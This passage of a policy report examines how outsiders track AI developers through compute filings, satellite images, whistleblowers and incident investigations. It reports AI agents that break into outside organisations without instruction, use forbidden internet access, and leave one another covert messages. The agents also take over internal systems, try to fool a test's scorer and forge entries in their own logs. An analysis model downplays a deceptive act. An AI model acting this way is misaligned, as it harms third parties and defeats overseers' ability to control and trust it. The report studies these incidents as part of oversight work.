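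### Filings, sales and news reports

Companies tell investors things they leave out of system cards. SpaceX's filing gave chip counts and megawatts for each stage of Colossus 2. Epoch AI has used the financial disclosures of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to compare their spending on computing with the estimated cost of their final training runs.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the five largest developers by combining such filings with power disclosures, analysts' estimates and Epoch's own work on data centres. It gives the results in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match the total.

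| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Outsiders know roughly how many chips Google has, but not how it divides them between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products, so the high estimate for DeepMind is two and a half times the low one. OpenAI is the only one of the five developers to have disclosed its total power capacity over several years.

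Chip sales have a similar limit. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for chip ownership uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the big cloud companies. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, often on secret terms, so even a complete record of chip buyers would not show who was training what.

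Reporters find things that analysts don't know to look for. For example, The New York Times first alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi. Some of the tracking isn't public. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model of data centres to companies. It adds that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

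### Testing what is on sale

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can measure its abilities without knowing anything about the chips. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 43 points on a general test of ability at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest. A tester who relies on a single score from a low effort setting can therefore badly underestimate a model.

Simple measurements can also hint at how a model works. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page describes a test of how long models take to start answering as the text they receive gets longer. Doubling the length of a long text roughly quadruples the wait for GPT-5.6 but roughly doubles it for Claude 5. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret even from the METR staff who work in its offices, but a paying customer can learn a little about it by timing the models' responses.

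Tests of public products are least informative about dangerous abilities, because safeguards hide what the model could do without them. These tests also can't show whether the company has a better model that it hasn't released.

### Chinese developers

China's government collects more information about the country's developers than foreigners can see. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any company offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and the company's own assessment of its risks. Officials who inspect a service can also ask about the source, scale and type of the training data, how people labelled it, and how the algorithm works.

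The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, publishes lists of registered services, but they show little beyond product and company names. China's generative AI measures deal mostly with what a service tells the public, and they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore use a powerful model internally without filing anything under the measures, much as an American developer can do so without publishing a transparency report in California.

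The Future of Life Institute found that Chinese companies publish few safety policies, but several publish the weights of their best-known models, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't. This lets people in other countries test dangerous abilities without the company's permission or filters. In tests so far, these models have trailed closed American ones. The British and American institutes found this for Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber capability and scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. This is a good measure of the models anyone can download, but it may understate what Chinese companies have, since they too can keep better models in-house.

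Foreigners can also look at the data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia where analysts judged, from the blur of cooling fans and the cars parked in front, that one building was running. A local government notice helped them work out when another was completed. They estimated the site's capacity at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

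The Horinger estimate depends heavily on identifying the chips, which Epoch AI thinks are Huawei's own. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt at Horinger supports about 40% as much computing as a megawatt at Colossus 2. Someone who counted the cooling towers correctly but assumed Nvidia's latest chips would overestimate the site's computing power by a factor of about 2.5. Epoch AI names Huawei as the owner of the chips but doesn't say who uses them.

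Leaks fill some of the gaps. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* analyses a transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, discussed the company's computing resources and training in unusual detail. It also examines whether Meituan, a delivery company, could have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, as the company claims. Such checks can show that a claim is physically possible, but not that it is true.

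### Developers with nothing to test

A company that sells nothing gives outsiders no product to examine. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, said at its launch that its only product would be a safe superintelligence. A company with that plan can go years without releasing anything, and most of SB 53 would not apply to it unless it had large revenues.

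Whether outsiders could spot a training run by such a company depends on the run's size. A run like Astra's, with 100,000 chips at about 2.1 kilowatts each, needs more than 200 megawatts. Epoch AI would have a fair chance of finding a site that size, but not of knowing which tenant was using it. On the assumptions used for Astra, a run that only just reaches California's threshold needs about 6,400 chips for 90 days, drawing roughly 14 megawatts. Epoch AI acknowledges that its database may be missing many sites under 100 megawatts, and some Amazon buildings house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Satellites can therefore help find the world's biggest projects, but they are a poor way to check which companies a law covers.

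On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest probably has ordinary uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that even the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The many other users included cloud customers and other businesses. But the gap in coverage still leaves a lot of hardware whose use outsiders can't account for.

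The public knows even less about military and classified projects. It doesn't know how many AI chips governments keep in secure facilities or whether any state is training a frontier model in secret. Barnett points out that a state without a secret programme would also have trouble proving it, because it would have to let rivals into its military sites. He thinks outsiders have one advantage because so few people can advance the most capable models. A government that hired many of them for a secret project might find it hard to hide their disappearance. Outsiders who noticed would learn that something was going on, but very little about what it was.

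Even agreements on military AI can be hard to examine. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement released after their talks included it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

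### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents".

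The direct alert channel between the U.S. and China was still being built in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) describes a speech in which Bessent said the channel would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. He also said the two governments intended to share good practice on testing new models before deployment.

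This channel could be valuable in an emergency. If an escaped AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, a prompt American call might stop Beijing from thinking the attack was deliberate. The channel will probably provide only modest information about AI development. The short public descriptions of it don't define a serious incident, and each government will presumably decide what to mention. A government can also report only the incidents it knows about, and even the European Commission learned of some of the summer's break-ins from the press. The public may never hear what the governments tell each other.

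### Verifying what chips do

Some researchers want governments to be able to verify how companies and other states use AI chips. Barnett writes that if governments agreed to limit training, they would need to track new chips from the factory, move large clusters into data centres open to inspection, and check what the chips were computing.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking newly made chips | Practical at present, because so few factories make them; finding chips already sold is considerably harder |
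| Gathering large clusters in inspected data centres | Needs an international agreement, and states may exclude military sites |
| Checking whether chips are training a model or running one | Not yet something that rival states could rely on; must resist tampering without exposing too much private work |
| Switching chips off and letting inspectors confirm it | Technically the simplest, but the chips can then do no useful work |

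The third measure would tell outsiders the most, since it addresses the question that satellite images leave open, but it is also the one Barnett can least guarantee. He writes that if states didn't trust the monitoring equipment, they might have to let inspectors see everything that runs on the chips. Companies that won't show METR their customers' data are unlikely to welcome such inspections.

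Developers could also evade the rules by training across many small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of uninspected clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data flows, though he concedes that a competent adversary might disguise them. As training methods improve, inspectors will have to cover ever smaller clusters.

His plan is designed to give rival states enough confidence to stop training, which requires much stronger evidence than ordinary reporting laws do. He acknowledges that such thorough monitoring may not suit governments that rely on companies' reports. A cruder version could still help them. A regulator with a confidential record of which developer used each large cluster, and for how long, could discover that a company had carried out a training run without reporting it, though not what the model could do.

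## Can employees tell outsiders what they know?

A developer's employees know what its unreleased models can do, which tests went badly and which projects the company has never mentioned. They can therefore tell outsiders when a disclosure is incomplete, which outsiders can rarely learn from satellite pictures or product tests. The law protects some employees who take this information to a government, but it gives much less protection to those who take it to a journalist or an evaluator.

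Even a government with subpoena power may need employees' help. The California attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). An employee who had worked on those incidents would know whether the state's list of them was complete.

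### What insiders have revealed so far

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an exit agreement promising never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so outsiders would not have known to ask about it. It became public after former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to stay quiet. OpenAI then removed the ban on criticism from its exit papers and said it would not enforce the ban in agreements already signed.

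In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, which Mowshowitz covers in *OpenAI #8*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that bar employees from criticising them over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Until that existed, they wanted companies not to punish employees who went public as a last resort. California later adopted some of these proposals, but not reporting to an independent organisation or protection for employees who go public as a last resort.

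Most public statements by employees are less specific. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what researchers could publish about risk. Miles Brundage also cited limits on publishing when he left that year (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, wrote in a farewell message that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm", according to a WIRED report relayed by Windows Central. An OpenAI executive rejected the claim. Three independent complaints about the same thing are decent evidence that OpenAI publishes its research selectively, but they don't show which studies are missing.

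The resignations of 2026 mostly show what insiders believe. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that the leading companies were "gaming with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Later that month, David Robinson left OpenAI's safety systems team and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic, as Geo News reported in *OpenAI firings* (2026). Almost 1,400 people signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and one signatory guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. The petition is useful because companies are unlikely to publish how many of their staff are alarmed. But even well-informed fears are hard to evaluate without the facts behind them, which confidentiality agreements usually cover.

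### Who SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" for certain disclosures, or from using a policy or contract to prevent those disclosures. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but may well exclude an engineer who runs the computing cluster and knows about a training run the company hasn't disclosed. The definition doesn't mention contractors.

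The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk
- that the developer has broken SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reporting

SB 53 protects reports of danger and lawbreaking much better than reports that a company has withheld information. The employee doesn't have to be right, but a reported danger must fit the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a high minimum for casualties or damage, and a report of lawbreaking must concern a failure to meet a legal duty. An employee who reveals that a company has a much better model than any it has announced may not be protected, because keeping quiet about the model may be legal and the model may not be dangerous enough to fit the definition.

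The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list journalists, academics, evaluators or foreign governments.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal process that covered employees can use anonymously, and employees need only act in good faith to use it. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share the disclosures at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. Anonymity may offer little protection, though, if only four people knew about the test in question.

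An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This demanding standard is probably the most valuable part of the protection.

An older California whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also protects employees in any job who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, a superior or a public body holding an inquiry. It would cover the cluster engineer only if the secret training run was illegal.

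### Brussels and Congress

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office launched an online tool that lets people who work with a developer report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting such breaches. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true.

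The directive can also protect someone who goes public. The person must normally have reported to the authorities first and received no appropriate response within three months, or in some cases six. They can go public without doing so if the public is in imminent danger, if the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach, or if reporting to them would risk retaliation. These protections apply through the national laws of EU countries, so although a researcher in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, she would probably struggle to use them against an American employer who fired her for it.

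The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give federal protection to employees and contractors who report concerns to regulators, the Justice Department, Congress or a superior. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover reports of a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. The bill appears not to have passed yet, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

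### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction carried by Hindustan Times, traces the dismissals to a news story. On 1 September, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Its security team suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, whom Balesni identifies as Ryan Greenblatt, then of the non-profit Redwood Research. The three had to unlock their personal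 phones, and investigators saw that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. OpenAI fired them a week later.

METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak says he and Greenblatt communicated about this on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

On 1 October, OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times. On 9 October, it said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that the firings were not about raising safety concerns (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). It hasn't said publicly what the information was or who received it.

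The researchers say they never got a written explanation. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and removed company secrets from it |
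| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

Neither side denies that the researchers talked to outsiders, that OpenAI had authorised at least some of these conversations, or that some took place on Signal. OpenAI says that Signal wasn't an approved app, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also says it had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, which makes the reason for her dismissal harder to understand.

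They disagree about whether any of the three shared confidential information, which all three deny doing, and whether their advocacy played a part. Over the summer, Balesni and others had urged companies not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Korbak had complained internally that METR might not get enough access. He believes OpenAI fired him for his warnings.

The public evidence doesn't settle this. OpenAI may have a good reason that it can't publish without exposing private matters or the secrets it wants to protect. It had a real leak to investigate, and disappearing messages make it impossible to check later what someone sent. Korbak, however, calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and a company that wanted to get rid of troublesome employees could make the same statement OpenAI did.

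Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that most outsiders who have discussed the case believe the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. In April 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers, and that OpenAI told him he would have got just a warning if he hadn't also sent the board a memo about poor security. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had also fired a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The record is a reason for suspicion, but outsiders never saw the evidence in those cases either.

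### After the dismissals

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Engadget reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that they wrote they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

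OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. The researchers had feared that it would use their dismissal to end work with evaluators, but it signed agreements with four of them in November. The agreements also clarified some of the rules, but not in a way that encourages candour, since Apollo can't talk freely with employees outside its approved list.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He isn't a neutral witness, but his claim is plausible because three people lost their jobs and nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly which rule they broke. A careful employee might respond by avoiding evaluators altogether. No lawsuit or formal complaint by the three appears to be public.

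### Would any law have protected them?

None of the four laws would clearly have protected a confidential conversation with METR, even about a serious danger.

| Law | Telling METR in confidence | Telling a reporter | Warning a superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | Yes, about a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | No | No | Yes, about a suspected breach of the law |
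| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only if the company had made METR its official reporting channel | Only as a last resort or in an emergency | Yes, about a suspected breach of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | No | No | Yes, including about a failure to respond to a specific danger |

The law is more likely to protect the researchers' warnings inside OpenAI than their conversations with METR. Korbak and Balesni are probably covered employees under SB 53. They would have to show that they raised their concerns with someone the law lists and described a specific and substantial danger. That could be difficult, because a warning that future models will be harder to monitor is fairly general. If they also showed that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce strong evidence that it would have fired them anyway. A trial might therefore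 reveal much more than either side has said publicly.

### The case against leaks

Companies have good reasons to restrict what employees tell outsiders. A leaked design could save a rival months of work, and a leaked security weakness could help a thief steal a model. Weeks before the dismissals became news, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging a meeting room at OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Even an employee who is sincerely worried about safety can misjudge which information is safe to disclose, and a company can't protect its secrets if each of its thousands of employees decides alone what to share.

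This is a strong argument against a general right to tell the press, but a much weaker one against telling an official who is bound to keep the secret. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects people from liability under trade secret law if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of the law.

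Lawmakers could amend SB 53 to also protect employees who report to outside evaluators, provided the evaluators have signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. METR's staff at Anthropic, for example, already read confidential material every day, so protecting an employee who tells them about a failed test would add little risk. The drawback is that companies might respond by admitting fewer evaluators, which they can do while admission remains voluntary.

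Clear written rules, like the ones Anthropic has given its staff about METR, would help in the meantime. But those rules exclude model architecture, and Balesni was worried about architectures that let models do more of their thinking where nobody can read it. It is hard to explain that danger properly without describing the design. An employee at either company who wanted to give a full warning outside the company would have to take it to the government, where officials might not understand it.

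## How did the incidents of 2026 come to light?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computer systems without being told to. These break-ins are a good test of outside monitoring because, for some of them, we can work out who found out what, and when.

The two best-documented cases involve OpenAI's agents. In June, one of them broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and in July, agents attacked Hugging Face. Less is known about Anthropic's cases. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

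| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June | From April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, reviewing old records | Anthropic, by its own account |
| When the developer knew | 20 July | By 12 August | Unclear |
| When the affected party heard from the developer | 20 July | 10 September | Unclear |
| When the public learned | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | 24 September | 30 July |
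| Days until the developer knew | 9 | Up to 54 | Unclear |
| Days until the affected party heard from the developer | 9 | 83 | Unclear |
| Days until the public learned | 5 (the attack), 10 (OpenAI's part) | 97 | 91 to 120 for the earliest |

Each delay is measured from the first day of the break-in. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, but the article gives no dates.

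This table can't include undiscovered incidents, so it probably makes delays look shorter than they are. A break-in from April that was still undiscovered in December would already have a longer delay than any listed here.

### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company caught the intrusion earlier that week, using AI software that searches its security records for anything unusual. The company had rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement.

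Hugging Face could tell that agents were responsible, but not whose they were. It thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or an open-weight model with none.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own computers. A victim unable to run such a model would have learned what happened more slowly, if at all.

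The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not know that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI disclosed this in its technical report of 26 August.

On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its research systems. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, when they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two. The software developer Willison (2026) recounts this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The two companies solved the case by comparing records that no outsider had.

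OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July and wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the statement gave little indication that the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert, or that OpenAI had confirmed its own role with Hugging Face's help. In its lawsuit, California later stressed instead that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only after hearing from Hugging Face. Both accounts omit important information that became known only through the longer report.

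### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's agent monitoring had picked up trouble well before the attack. According to its technical report:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and getting forbidden access to the internet.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of hacking ability, in which agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
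- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut it down, made some fixes and told the maker of the software about the flaw.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of those tests within days.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realize at the time how significant the message board was. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

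The alerts worked, at least in part, but the people who received them decided they weren't serious enough. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's incident records could have questioned that decision before anyone got hurt. OpenAI had no embedded evaluators in July, and nobody else outside the company could see the alerts.

Outsiders also could not have known much about the model responsible. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that only a small number of employees used. OpenAI called it a "pre-release model" in its first announcement, then clarified a week later that the company had never intended to release it. A model like that would normally never get a system card. The public learned of the model because it had helped to break into another company.

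### Six days on site

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers examine how its agents had behaved. The results appeared four weeks later in a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which had contracted Greenblatt to help them. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models, this time worth roughly $400,000.

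The three expected to spend two days at OpenAI. They ended up spending six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps that they had pointed out in their drafts. They worked from:

- the contents of the agents' main message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers

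They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask the company for data. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too.

At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their last visit, OpenAI gave them a far larger set. To test how complete it was, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in the larger set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

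That checks whether the records are complete, which outsiders can rarely do. It worked because the investigators had two sets of records that should match, so a missing transcript would have left a message with no author. But the method can't detect an agent that never used the board. The investigators found some agents exchanging files elsewhere, though they think this was a small share of the communication.

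### What the investigators found

Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had a task that was impossible to complete as instructed. The test's designers hadn't intended this, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be hacked in the required way.

The investigation changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had announced in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the software that scored the test, so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

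The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators looked for subtler tampering and found none, but they acknowledge that a good enough forgery might have left no trace in the transcripts.

### How far to trust the investigation

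Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could have read all this material in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol was also one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, so the investigators were using a model to judge agents that included copies of itself. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it played down a plainly deceptive act. They didn't catch it lying, but aren't confident that they would have. I still think their main findings are credible, because the number of agents on the board and the general subject of their messages don't depend on one model's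 reading of one transcript. Claims about what particular agents were thinking are less reliable.

The investigation's scope is a bigger limitation. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators weren't asked to examine the message boards that agents had used since May, or the agents' takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. Their agreement also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry were adequate. OpenAI covered some of this in its own 37-page report, published the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and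 hadn't checked its claims.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private version had more than a hundred. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The wish to keep companies willing to invite outsiders affected some of the wording and redactions, as it did with the *Frontier Risk Report*, but the investigators stand by their conclusions.

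The day before it reached the agreement, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the requirements, including running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. METR got most of the transcripts and the interviews, but not the main model or the training data.

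A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, with legislation to compel it after a sufficiently serious incident. The comparison is a good one, because an airline doesn't get to decide which days before a crash investigators may look at. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting investigators when no law required it, and for providing more data when they asked, but a company with more to hide could have declined.

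### Ninety-seven days in Australia

In the Medicare case, by contrast, the victim didn't notice the intrusion. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

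The attack on Hugging Face eventually exposed the Medicare break-in. OpenAI responded to the attack by reviewing what it described as billions of past runs by its agents, and its security team had written up the break-in by 12 August. OpenAI waited another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the rest from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages:

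| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, rates the incident as low in impact and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
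| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the break-in |

The agency was also responsible for some of this delay, because it took a day and a half to open the email and four more days to confirm the problem. On 18 September, its head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A recently hacked government can have its own reasons for keeping quiet, so telling the victim doesn't guarantee that the public will find out. The timeline is available only because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents, which the government released on 23 November.

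The break-in was fairly minor, but it was worryingly easy to miss. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called its impact low, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the break-in "might not have been discovered" if the company hadn't sent its email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called OpenAI's response "not good enough". He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had learned to give warning even with partial information.

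That lesson would be easier to enforce if Australia had a reporting law. The government is considering one for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a law. Separately, Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reported days after the announcement that a Senate inquiry had called both companies' chief executives to appear.

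By the time Kwon testified, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Its review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 chips and cost more than $500,000 a day. No outsider has those records, and few could afford to search them. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it hadn't found any cases involving Australian government websites. That is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic searched as thoroughly as OpenAI did, and Australia has no obvious way to check.

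### California asks for the whole list

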